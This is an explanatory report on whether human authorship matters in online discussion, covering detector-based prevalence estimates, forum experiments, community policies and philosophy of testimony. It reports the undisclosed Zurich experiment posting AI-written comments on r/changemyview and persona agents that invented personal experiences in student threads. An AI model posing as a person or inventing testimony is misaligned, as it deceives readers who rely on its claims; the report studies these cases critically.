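# Why people value human authorship in online discussion, and whether that value can survive capable text generators

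## What people get from online discussion, and how machine-written text entered it

Online discussion is the exchange of written posts, mostly among strangers, in forums, comment threads and support groups. Until late 2022, readers could assume that a fluent post came from a person, because few programs could write one. Text generators, AI systems that write fluent text on request, ended that assumption. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge bodies of text to predict the next word. The best known, ChatGPT, came out on 30 November 2022. Many readers object to machine-written text, meaning text whose wording comes mostly from a generator, even when they can find no fault in it. Their objection implies that human authorship has a value of its own. In this report, a post has human authorship when a person composed its words and stands behind them.

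In the thread *AI replies*, a member of a British forum for autistic people described answers that at first seemed kind and understanding. After a while the member, who had tried ChatGPT a few times, decided that a generator had written them and felt uncomfortable, though the replies themselves had not changed. The member allowed that the people posting them might have meant well. Another participant more bluntly compared the experience to "going in for a hug and hitting a shop mannequin".

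Unlike that member, who only suspected a machine, readers of r/changemyview found out for certain. On this subreddit (a topic community on the discussion site Reddit), people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted comments written by a text generator there without telling anyone. The 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. Trust was a theme in the roughly 1,500 comments that followed when the moderators revealed the experiment, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). An argument good enough to change someone's mind in January was no worse in April, which leaves the question of what its readers had lost.

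### What people come for

Information is only part of what people seek in online discussion. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) follows older research in distinguishing informational support from emotional support. Informational support consists of facts and procedures, and a machine that gets them right can replace the person who used to supply them. Emotional support consists of recognition, which counts because a person chose to give it. Someone posting in r/GriefSupport wants, in Ibrahim and Zaki's phrase, "a witness rather than a fact". A text generator answers whoever prompts it, so a sympathetic reply from one doesn't show that anybody noticed the person posting.

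*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people answer strangers' questions for free, and lists reputation, reciprocity, belonging, recognition and enjoyment. Most of these motives depend on other people. Reputation exists only in other members' opinions, and a person who spends an hour on an answer generally wants somebody to read it. In the paper's survey of 217 people and interviews with 11, participants used AI for convenience but still took complex, ambiguous or trust-sensitive questions to communities. The researchers recruited largely through such communities, so the survey probably under-represents people who have stopped using them.

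Readers also want a sense of what others think. Someone who skims a hundred comments on a new tax learns how people are reacting to it, even if none of the comments is clever. If text generators wrote half of them, the reader would be misinformed about people's opinions, even if every comment made sense.

Even people who can talk to an AI companion at any hour look for other people to talk to about it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a subreddit whose members discuss their AI companions. About a third of the posts addressed reasons for taking part, and the most common reason was community and belonging.

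Posting habits give mixed evidence on how much online communities depend on people's need for information. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that prizes short, correct answers, new questions fell by 76.5% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2024, according to a count that Pang and colleagues cite. This could mean that people leave once a machine can answer their questions. But Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 informational subreddits, on subjects such as law, money and medicine, with 90 hobby subreddits over the same months and found no decline. Their results rule out any fall larger than 3.4%. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence about settled habits.

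### Three things "human" can mean

A reader who asks for "a human" may want any of three things: that a person holds the account, that a person composed the words, or that a person stands behind the claims, which means believing them and being ready to answer for them when someone objects. In ordinary conversation all three are true at once, so nobody needs to distinguish them, but some can be true without the others.

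- **A person holds the account and stands behind the claims, but did not compose all the words.** midtermist12, who posts on a forum for the effective altruism movement, is "unapologetic" about using AI tools to contribute to discussions within limited time.
- **People hold the accounts, but nobody composed the words or stands behind them.** This was the position in the Zurich experiment. The researchers did read each comment before posting it, as the programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, records, but they were checking for harmful or unethical content. Approving a comment as harmless is a long way from asserting it.
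- **A person composed the words, and nothing else holds.** A program reposts a popular comment that someone wrote years ago, to collect votes for an automated account.
- **A person stands behind the claims, and nothing else holds.** A charity's director approves an apology that a generator drafted and an automated account published. The director will take the angry calls.

Internet trolls are another case, since they post their own words from their own accounts without believing them. Human authorship, in the sense of a person meaning what they write, was therefore never guaranteed, even when people wrote every post. Proof of personhood, a check that a real person holds an account, also establishes less than it seems to. It doesn't show that the account holder believes the posts, or even wrote them, because they can still paste in generated text.

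### From spelling correction to unattended bots

How much of the composing a machine does also varies. At the low end, a spelling checker fixes a typo, a grammar tool rewrites a clumsy sentence, or a generator tidies a paragraph whose argument is already there. Further along, the poster types three rough points and gets back five smooth paragraphs. All of this is AI-assisted text as long as a person is still doing the composing, which is doubtful in the last case. The machine does more still when a person pastes in a whole generated comment or glances over a batch of them before posting. At the far end, an unattended bot finds threads and replies to them.

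Communities disagree about which uses on this range are acceptable. Hacker News' *Guidelines*, the rules of a forum popular with programmers, ban AI-edited comments as well as generated ones because the site "is for conversation between humans". The comment *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* calls that line arbitrary, since members already use spell-checkers and thesauruses and may ask a friend to proofread. The comparison is fair for light editing but much weaker for a comment that began as a one-line prompt, because a thesaurus does not supply the opinion.

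The amount of generated wording is also a poor guide to what the person contributed. A translation program replaces every word of a post, but the ideas are still the author's. The *Ask HN* thread is about the opposite case, replies in which the poster says they asked a chatbot and then pastes its answer. These replies deceive nobody, but the member who started the thread wanted them gone because they got in the way of "real text from real humans".

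All these practices mix on a busy platform. The journalist Jason Koebler calls the result the "Zombie Internet", which Willison (2026), in *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*, contrasts with the "Dead Internet", where bots talk only to one another. On the Zombie Internet, people talk to other people and to bots, and they also send AI agents (programs that act on instructions with little supervision) to talk for them.

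### How common machine-written text is

Generated text carries no dependable mark of its origin, so the large counts depend on detectors, software that estimates how much of a text a generator wrote. Detectors make mistakes in both directions. The newest platform-by-platform figures come from a company that sells one, Pangram. Its browser extension scans posts as users scroll past them, and between April and June 2026 it collected just over a million posts from users who had agreed to share their results. The Decoder gives the share that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated:

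| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Estimates of machine-written text are far higher for LinkedIn, where people post under their real names for professional contacts, than for Reddit, where most people are anonymous. This is the opposite of what we would expect if anonymity encouraged machine writing. LinkedIn had for years offered an AI writing tool in its posting box, which must account for some of the gap.

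On Reddit, the split between posts and replies matters more than the average share of AI-generated text, because most of the conversation happens in replies. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reports that Pangram classed 11.6% of top-level posts as AI-generated and 98.1% of replies as human-written. Ibrahim and Zaki used a different detector and found a compatible pattern. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of machine-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational subreddits than in hobby ones, while comments showed no such extra rise. Their method would miss an increase that was equal in both kinds of subreddit.

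Pangram's figures come from people who chose to install its detector. Its chief executive, Max Spero, says in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are probably a "lower bound", because these users are more likely to block accounts that post generated text. That is plausible, but people whose feeds are full of such text also have the most reason to install a detector, which would push the figures up.

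The most detailed academic study of Reddit is an older one, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025). It covers 51 subreddits, chosen from the thousand with the most subscribers to represent five kinds of community: information seeking, social support, discussion, identity and chit-chat. The data include everything posted there from January 2022 to December 2024, about 38 million comments and 4 million submissions. The study's detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to measure how probable a text's wording is compared with altered versions of it. Text generators tend to produce probable wording, so their text tends to score as more probable than the altered versions.

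The team set the bar high. They counted a text as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 0.99 or more, and they dropped anything under 250 tokens (word fragments; 250 come to a little under 200 words). That left 9 million comments, less than a quarter of the total. Among these, machine-written text was rare, with peaks in particular months:

- 8.46% in r/teenagers (February 2023)
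- 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice (July 2023)
- 6.33% in r/askscience (July 2023)
- 3.13% in r/funny (May 2023)
- 1.28% in r/politics (September 2023)

Forums on the most painful subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had very little. About 2% of active users produced all of it.

These numbers are a lower bound. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles the estimate, as La Cava and colleagues point out. The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is also the least reliable, because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. Many of those comments lacked punctuation and were repetitive. The researchers attribute them to primitive early generators, but bored teenagers typing the same thing repeatedly could produce the same signal.

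nss magazine's *Is Reddit the last truly social space?* reports that Originality.ai, another detector vendor, judged 14.7% of Reddit posts in 2025 to be probably AI-generated. That is more than three times Pangram's 4.4% for Reddit as a whole, but not far from its 11.6% for top-level posts. For LinkedIn, PPC Land cites an Originality.ai figure of 53.7%, based on 3,368 long posts by 99 influential profiles, who may well write differently from other users. Estimates also depend on what counts as AI-generated. Pangram classed 23.9% of long articles on X as fully generated and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted, so the share is about a quarter if only the first group counts and nearly half if both do.

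Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend heavily on method. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, a figure diluted by old pages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24% of all pages in August 2026, old ones included. Pew sampled only English pages, but that doesn't explain its lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text more common in English than in other languages. They corrected for the detectors' known errors and weighted their sample to match the web, whereas Pew counted the pages its detector flagged.

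Both teams used Open Pangram, a free detector related to Pangram's commercial product. Rutgers' *Social AI Feed Detector* project is collecting posts from volunteers' X and LinkedIn feeds and also sends them to Pangram. Because related detectors could share the same blind spots, agreement among these sources is weaker confirmation than it looks. The ranking of platforms is more reliable than any single percentage. LinkedIn has a much higher rate of machine-written text than Reddit in every comparison here, and *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) credits Reddit's low rate partly to its volunteer moderators.

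Readers do not seem to score machine-written comments lower than human-written ones. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on the two across 102 subreddit-month pairs. The votes differed reliably in 26 pairs, and machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. The comparison did not control for topic or the author's popularity, but it provides no evidence that readers dislike machine-written text as such.

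People hold four different views on the value of human authorship. Some think it adds nothing to the text, so a good comment is just as good if a machine wrote it. Others treat a post as testimony, which readers have reason to believe because a particular person asserts it and answers for it. A third group values writing as proof of effort, because a careful post used to show that its author had spent time and knew something, whereas a generator can produce the same post with little effort. Still others say that people come to discussion for company, which text can't provide unless somebody is behind it.

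## The view that only the text matters

A comment that correctly explains why a bridge collapsed is still correct if a text generator wrote it. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* applies this reasoning to Hacker News. It says that dismissing an insightful comment because AI helped write it is a "genetic fallacy", which means judging an argument by its source rather than its merits. On this view, readers wanted quality, and human authorship may have been a useful sign of it while machines wrote badly.

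The view that only the text matters implies that machines could post openly. In March 2026 LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that authors must label substantial generated text. One commenter proposed instead giving language models their own accounts, so that they could gain or lose karma (the site's vote score) and be held accountable for nonsense as people are. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* suggests a milder rule, that a person must improve generated text enough to make it worth reading before posting it, unless the post presents it as a sample.

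A reader commits a fallacy by concluding that an argument is wrong because a machine wrote it, but not by skipping the post without judging the argument. The source can also be relevant evidence. A court can reasonably discount the testimony of a witness whom one side has paid, because it can't see for itself what the witness saw. Hacker News bans generated comments without claiming that they are false, just as chess tournaments ban computer assistance even though the computer's moves are better.

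### Help with the wording

Writers have always had help from editors and translators, and few readers feel cheated by it. On Hacker News, a user called edanm, replying to the moderator dang, found the line around AI editing hard to draw, and many users evidently can't tell when they have crossed it. When dang looked into comments the site had classed as generated, the commenter had usually used a tool such as a grammar checker without thinking of it as AI editing. That is a reason to be lenient with these users, but it also weakens the comparison between such tools and older spell-checkers, which didn't leave a language model's habits in the text.

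Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, described a more ambitious method in the LessWrong thread. He often dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's text generator Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought the new policy would have required him to label several of his popular posts as generated, and he expected readers to ignore posts with that label. Another author was two-thirds of the way through writing a long series in much the same way.

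Nanda offered to declare that he stood by a piece "as much as if I'd written it myself". A moderator replied that people, including many with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of them. The moderators still found the four posts he had linked acceptable, and the site's detector scored all four at zero. Nanda's offer was also a concession to the other side, since readers would have no use for such a promise if only the text mattered.

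A rule about wording can also miss what readers most need to know. One LessWrong commenter cared much more about whether a generator supplied a post's facts than about whether it wrote the sentences. The LessWrong policy requires a label when someone checks every fact but lets a generator rewrite the paragraphs, but not when someone repeats a generator's mistaken research in their own words.

### Who gets to take part

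Text generators can help people join discussions they would otherwise stay out of. midtermist12, who has a full-time job, says the alternative to one AI-assisted post was "no post at all". Readers who thought it "felt AI-ish" demanded a level of rigour that, according to midtermist12, they don't ask of similarly provocative posts. The larger worry is that seeing this kind of reception will deter others from posting, such as an expert who struggles to structure an argument or a parent with half an hour free.

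People writing in a second language have an even stronger case. *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* describes how LessWrong removed a comment as LLM-generated after its writer had asked an LLM to review the grammar and phrasing. The comment drew on psychology and personal experience to discuss why people idealise foreign cultures. The writer objects that a thoughtful post can be rejected because its English is too clean, when a native speaker's poor post would be accepted for sounding human.

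In *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, another user compared two of their own comments from the same discussion. The one written with help from Claude, Anthropic's text generator, had 13 upvotes, and the one written without help had 1. This gap explains why the user was reluctant to give Claude up, though two comments are too few to show that Claude caused it.

In response to the access argument, dang, a Hacker News moderator, says that non-native speakers nearly always do just fine, and thinks the site would be better off with what they "originally wrote". kelnos, a user, wants comments that come entirely from a human brain, but would still let someone unsure of their English use an LLM to fix errors that might confuse readers. dang's reassurance is useful to people who would post anyway, but it is weaker evidence about people who are too nervous or busy to post, because a moderator sees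 only the comments people post.

Still, the access argument doesn't show that authorship is worthless. It justifies helping people express their ideas, but not indifference to whether a post expresses anyone's ideas. Someone who values human authorship highly can welcome a translated post, because it keeps its author's ideas.

### What a reader can check alone

A reader can safely ignore who wrote a text only if the text contains what they need to judge it. A mathematical proof comes closest. Anyone with the training can check that each step follows from earlier ones, and if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. The reader still has to check that the theorem is the one they care about, but they don't have to trust the author. Code is nearly as good because a reader can run it, but tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to look for.

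The view that only the text matters is weakest for personal experience. Suppose a tenant asks a forum how to recover a deposit. A reply might quote the relevant law, say that the writer's own landlord paid up after one firm letter, and advise against going to court. The tenant can look up the law but can't check the story about the landlord. If a generator invented that story, it is worthless as evidence, however well it reads. The tenant can weigh any reasons the reply gives for its advice, but part of the advice's force comes from the writer having been through a dispute.

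Willison (2026) makes a similar distinction in his own work. He lets LLMs update the documentation for his code, but he himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I". He even removes a generated remark that a design makes code easier to maintain, because the reason is made up.

For proofs and code, the case for ignoring authorship gets stronger as generators improve. When ChatGPT came out, its attempts at hard proofs were so unreliable that it made sense to skip them. The best models of 2026 can prove difficult theorems and write large working programs, so a reader who refuses to look at their output now misses correct answers. Better generators don't strengthen the case in the same way for accounts of personal experience, because a model that can describe a divorce more convincingly still hasn't been through one.

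Even checkable work takes time to check. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a discussion among developers of the programming language Rust, one critic says the project's policy creates "a presumption of inferiority" around AI-assisted contributions, but also sympathises with reviewers who face many poor submissions. A reviewer with fifty submissions and one free evening has to choose which to read, and origin can be a reasonable guide, but only while generated submissions are worse on average.

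Some defenders of AI-assisted writing would leave the choice to votes. La Cava and colleagues found no sign in Reddit votes that readers mark down machine-written comments, which fits the idea that people reward good text whatever its source. But readers can vote only on what they notice, and they can miss serious errors. Commenters on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* discussed a post on solar storms that LessWrong had highlighted, whose author had used LLMs in the research. Jeffrey Heninger, another user, later showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post conceded that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main point was sound and most complaints about the use of LLMs were misplaced. Plasma physics can be checked, but few people on a general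 forum know enough to do it, so most readers have to trust someone else.

### Whether generators improve discussion

If only the text matters, the case for welcoming generators depends on whether they improve discussion. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested this with a representative sample of 680 people in the United States. They built a forum resembling Reddit, put participants into groups of five, and randomly gave each group either no AI or one of four tools. Each group held three live ten-minute discussions, opening with material from real Reddit threads. The topics were cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Participants given a tool were free to ignore it.

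| Tool | What it did | Participants who used it | Rating of replies received, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answered questions in a sidebar | 94% | −0.18 (p = 0.08) |
| Conversation starter | Suggested ways to join in | 72% | −0.29 (p = 0.004) |
| Feedback | Commented on a draft | 75% | −0.09 (p = 0.39) |
| Suggestions | Offered three ready-made replies | 64% | +0.07 (p = 0.53) |

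The last column compares participants' ratings, from 1 to 5, of the replies to their own comments, after adjusting for differences such as age and politics. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

People wrote longer comments with all four AI tools. Comments averaged about 29 words with the chat assistant, compared with 19 without AI. Afterward, people who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies were more inclined to say that AI would make them likelier to join online discussions. Only the conversation starter spread participation more evenly within groups. It was also the only tool that significantly increased the odds of a comment getting a reply, by about a third.

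Participants in the chat and conversation-starter groups rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality than participants without AI did, even though the conversation starter did the most to draw people in. Every tool increased dislikes.

Møller and colleagues conclude that AI lowers the quality of the human conversation that follows it. Their evidence is the ratings of replies, but only one tool, the conversation starter, has a clear effect in the adjusted comparison. Everyone in a group had the same tool, so the person replying may have used it too. The ratings therefore don't isolate AI's effect on people who write without it in a thread where others use it.

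The low ratings may not reflect the text alone. In the chat groups, only 13 to 16% of comments overlapped with the assistant's wording, yet participants suspected about 39% of the others in those groups of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without it. Nobody told them which comments were AI-assisted, but they had an AI tool themselves and could guess that others did too. Some may have marked down good comments because they suspected AI use, which is the prejudice that people who care only about the text object to. The experiment can't separate that prejudice from a real fall in quality.

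All four tools ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Møller and colleagues collected the data in January 2025 and published the study in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. In written feedback, 34 participants called the AI's responses too generic, a fault that newer models or better instructions might reduce. The results are therefore weak evidence about text from current models.

One fault, repetitiveness, persisted in a later model. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 120 Reddit discussions and measured how similar in meaning the comments in each thread were. Human threads averaged 0.225 and generated ones 0.541, with higher scores meaning more similar comments. Giving the model a range of personas, with different ages, genders and writing styles, reduced its score only to 0.458. Someone who cares only about text should also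 mind this, since a comment can be good on its own and still add nothing to a thread that already has four like it.

Generators have done better in experiments that gave them a specific job. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, the second with 2,611 people, in which small groups discussed AI in healthcare while a bot added arguments that nobody had raised. The range of arguments widened even when participants knew the bot was an AI. This is good evidence for the view, because readers can consider a missing argument without knowing anything about its author. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* that AI-written summaries improved people's comments but made people engage less.

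Chakraborty and colleagues also let AI agents join real conversations. In November 2026 they assigned 221 students to nine threads about Thanksgiving: three without AI, three with generic agents and three with agents that had personas. The share of participants who got no reply was 63% without AI, 27% with generic agents and 21% with persona agents. Much of that drop came from the agents' own replies, which reached about two-thirds of participants. Compared with the threads without AI, students replied to one another less often when generic agents were present and about as often when persona agents were. They were not noticeably more likely to post a second time with either kind of agent.

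The students' own posts became more varied when agents took part, with similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. This is promising, but it comes from three threads per condition on a friendly topic. Students in the threads with generic agents also felt more heard, rating this 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in threads without AI.

The persona agents had no such effect, although they wrote more like people. They used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, against 7% for the generic agents, and often shared personal experiences. A student reading for company or amusement might not have minded that the Thanksgivings the agents described never happened, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know how other people spend the holiday.

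## The view that a post is a person's testimony

Readers can't check much of what people tell one another online, so they have to take somebody's word for it. According to the testimony view, a generated post may be well written and even true, but nobody has given their word for it.

### What an asserter takes on

To assert something is to claim that it is true. Someone who says "the clinic shuts at noon on Fridays" usually asserts it, but an actor who speaks the same line on stage doesn't. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper about language models, classifies quoting, reciting and acting a part as non-assertive, because the speaker doesn't present the words as their own claim.

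Asserting something creates obligations, which philosophers describe in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces one account to C. S. Peirce, who thought that anyone who asserts a falsehood without a good excuse is liable to a penalty, if only a moral one. Michael Rescorla holds that when somebody challenges a claim, the speaker must defend it or take it back. Sanford Goldberg adds that a listener can refer challenges back to the original speaker.

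Forum members treat a post as its author's testimony. If someone writes that a cheap charger ruined their phone, other members will probably ask which charger it was, and will trust the author less if they learn that the author never owned one. A member who repeats the warning can link to the original post and leave its author to defend it.

### Evidence or assurance

Philosophers disagree about why a person's word is a reason to believe anything. On the evidence account, it is a reason in the same way a thermometer reading is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the usual reasoning with a friend who says he has a new puppy. He is usually right about such things, so the listener concludes that he has one. One objection is that people seem justified in following a stranger's directions in a foreign country, though they know almost nothing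 about the stranger.

On the assurance account, a speaker who tells a listener something gives her word that it is true, which is different from giving evidence. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) imagines a woman who tells a man it is noon because she sees that he needs to know the time. If he has no particular doubt about her watch but still won't take her word for it, she can reasonably feel slighted. She would have no such complaint against a passer-by who overheard her and ignored it, because she never invited the passer-by to trust her. Her invitation also entitles the man to ask for her reasons if someone challenges him about the time, and if she has none, she has misled him. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) similarly separates believing a speaker from believing a statement, and describes the speaker as explicitly taking responsibility for the statement's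 truth.

Supporters of this account say that assurance differs from evidence because it depends on intention. A fingerprint left in a shop by accident is still evidence that someone was there, but nobody can assure another person of something by accident.

Eavesdroppers are a problem for the assurance account. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows as much about your friend as you do, secretly overhears. Her reasons for believing it seem as good as yours, although your friend assured only you. *The epistemology of testimonial trust* describes a related dilemma. If an unreliable speaker's assurance can justify a belief, trust creates reasons out of nothing. If only a reliable speaker's assurance can, the speaker's reliability alone seems to justify the belief.

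Many forum readers are close to being eavesdroppers, since they never post and may arrive years later through a search engine. Hinchman allows that a writer can address a whole readership, such as a journal's, so a forum post may be an assurance to everyone who reads the forum. It is less clear that its author was assuring someone who finds it ten years later.

The choice between the two accounts affects how much human authorship is worth. On the evidence account, readers need a reliable source, and a generator with a good enough record would do. Löschke similarly argues in *Credible LLMs* that people should assess language models on their credibility rather than their trustworthiness. On the assurance account, somebody also has to take responsibility. DuVall accepts in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026) that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but finds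 that none of the three main approaches to testimony justifies believing a statement merely because a model produced it. Even readers who only want reliability may struggle to judge it. Magnus reviews how people assess more familiar sources in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) and concludes that chatbots present a new problem.

### TsviBT's argument

TsviBT (2025) makes this case at length for readers of LessWrong in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. TsviBT argues that the thinking behind a text affects how a reader should interpret it and deal with its author. The essay opens with the objection that this thinking can't matter, because two people could think along different lines and still publish identical texts, and a reader sees only the text. But a reader should react differently to "That bridge is unsafe" if an engineer wrote it after an inspection than if a teenager was repeating a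 rumour.

Readers have to trust one another about so much that they take precautions. They remember who has been right about what, and may trust one friend on maths and another on dealing with emotions. They also ask questions to clarify a claim or check whether it is consistent.

They also trace claims to their source. In TsviBT's example, David thinks people should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one independent source.

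TsviBT argues that generated text defeats all these precautions. A poster who turns out to be wrong may say the text was only machine output, which makes their record meaningless. Nobody can explain what the text meant or come back later with a better version of the idea. And because a generator blends what many people have written without naming them, readers can't find the person a claim came from.

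This is too strong in places. Models that search the web can link to their sources, and a person who pastes in generated text still has an account, a reputation and the ability to reply. But the poster may not be able to answer questions about the text. Someone who posts an explanation of interest rates that they don't understand will have to take every follow-up question back to the generator.

TsviBT also asks what a poster could gain by using generated text. If the text contains something surprising, either the poster hasn't investigated it and doesn't know enough to post it, or they have and could write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The argument is weakest where it assumes that anyone who has investigated a subject could write something better, since a nurse may know a great deal about wound care and still write poor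 English.

### Whether generators think, and whose words they are

The essay combines two premises: that generators have no thought behind their words, and that the words are not the poster's own.

TsviBT limited the premise about thought to "as of 2025", and commenters disputed even that. One pointed out that GPT-5-thinking, an OpenAI model, could work through a hard scientific task, write code for it and correct itself, although it learned nothing lasting from the exchange. TsviBT replied to another critic that models probably have the mental states needed for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but that they lack the deeper processes that create new concepts, which novel science especially needs. A third commenter called the essay's wording an overclaim, but would have agreed that models do not consistently try to discover new concepts. Given what models can now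 prove, the premise is harder to defend than when TsviBT wrote.

Philosophers are divided too. According to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, many of them class AI output as "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for the truth. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* argues that AI systems can testify and that the weaker label "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the argument that assertion requires intentions, which language models may not have. It replies that people could call the output "quasi-assertion" and still learn from it much as they learn from assertions. It also quotes a question about why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does.

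The airport example also supports a different conclusion. Passengers can rely on the computer's announcement without deciding whether the computer has intentions, because the airport is accountable for it. The airport runs the computer and has to deal with any passengers sent to the wrong gate.

The premise that the words are not the poster's own therefore holds even if generators turn out to think. Suppose a member passes off a brilliant friend's long answer as their own. The friend put plenty of thought into it, but readers who question the member, or come to trust the member's judgement, are dealing with the wrong person. The top comment under TsviBT's essay makes the same point, that even if LLMs are minds, text from one is "not your testimony".

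This premise alone supports a narrower conclusion than TsviBT's. It counts against passing off generated text as one's own, but not against posting it with a label, which is a form of quotation. It also does not show that the text is useless to readers. LessWrong's labelling policy is based on this argument.

### Vouching that a post is worth reading

One LessWrong moderator, commenting on the policy, cared less about false "I" statements in generated text than about the "implicit vouching that each statement is interesting" and adds something to a broader conversation.

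A poster can check every fact and still fail to keep that promise. Suppose someone asks which of two laptops to buy and receives eight accurate paragraphs about battery chemistry, screen types and the history of the trackpad. Someone who wrote those paragraphs would have had at least some reason to include each one, but a poster who generated them and skimmed them for errors may never have considered whether the person asking needed them.

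Human authorship doesn't guarantee that a post is worth reading, because people ramble too. But members who ramble get a reputation for it, and others learn to skip their posts. The moderator thought that more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users would be wrong to give LLMs a significant part in their writing. Methods like Neel Nanda's, which begin and end with a lot of human work, seemed fine to the moderator.

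### Two identical posts about a drug

Suppose someone about to start taking a drug finds this post on a patients' forum: "I had nightmares every night for the first fortnight. They stopped when I switched to taking it in the morning." A patient might have written the post, or a text generator might have produced the same words when somebody asked for a realistic post about side effects.

The patient's post is evidence because patients are more likely to report nightmares if the drug causes them. Suppose they are three times as likely, and the reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that the drug causes nightmares, which is odds of 1 to 4. The post triples those odds to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. If the generator would have produced its post whether or not the drug causes nightmares, the reader should stay at 20%.

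The gap between real and invented reports widens as posts accumulate. Reports from three independent patients raise the odds to 27 to 4, or about 87%, while three invented posts leave the figure at 20%. Three posts that retell one patient's story count as one report, so the reader should stop at 43%, just as David should count Eve's accusation once.

A generator may have mentioned nightmares because its training data included real patients' reports of them. Its post then carries some information, but the reader can't tell how many reports there were and may already have counted them.

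This calculation uses only the evidence account. On the assurance account, the patient has also accepted responsibility for the story. If readers ask, the patient can say what dose they took, what other medicines they were taking and whether the nightmares came back. A generator can answer the same questions only by inventing more of the story. Readers can blame the patient for making up the nightmares, but if a generator made them up, they can blame only whoever posted the text, who may never have taken the drug.

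A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. One gives an easily verified 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of how human rights abuses happened. If an LLM had written both, only the counterexample would still be valuable, whether or not readers could tell that it had.

### Who can stand behind a post

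The testimony view is less clear when a poster generates a text, checks every sentence and endorses all of it. On Peirce's account, that person has asserted the text, because someone who asserts a claim has to accept responsibility for it but doesn't have to write the words. People who sign a petition also accept responsibility for words they didn't write. TsviBT accepts that the objection to posting generated text weakens as the poster changes more of it, but expects that anyone who thought hard about such a text would change a lot of it.

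The commenters had a real example, a post by the LessWrong author Buck that Claude Opus 4.1 helped to write. It included personal statements, such as that spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager was "basically great for me". One commenter picked out two such passages as the kind that lose their value if a machine made them up. Buck then posted the original draft, which contained both passages word for word. The testimony was Buck's own, but readers could confirm this only because Buck had kept the draft and was willing to share it.

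Endorsement can also be shallow, since people approve sentences they would never have written. A LessWrong moderator warned Nanda that people are bad at judging whether they stand by generated text. A better test is whether the poster can answer questions about the text without going back to the generator. Someone who can do that has given readers what they need to rely on the claims. TsviBT also wants posters to choose their own words, because those words show how they think, including where their thinking is rough.

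Ghostwriting raises the same problem without a machine. People accept that a minister didn't write her own speech, because she will have to answer for it in parliament. One commenter on TsviBT's essay thought that hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft was open to nearly the same objections as using an LLM, and that only the much higher price of ghostwriters had kept it from becoming a problem. This seems right about somebody who hands over three lines and gets back an essay, but a ghostwriter who interviews a client for weeks and writes down what the client says is more like a translator.

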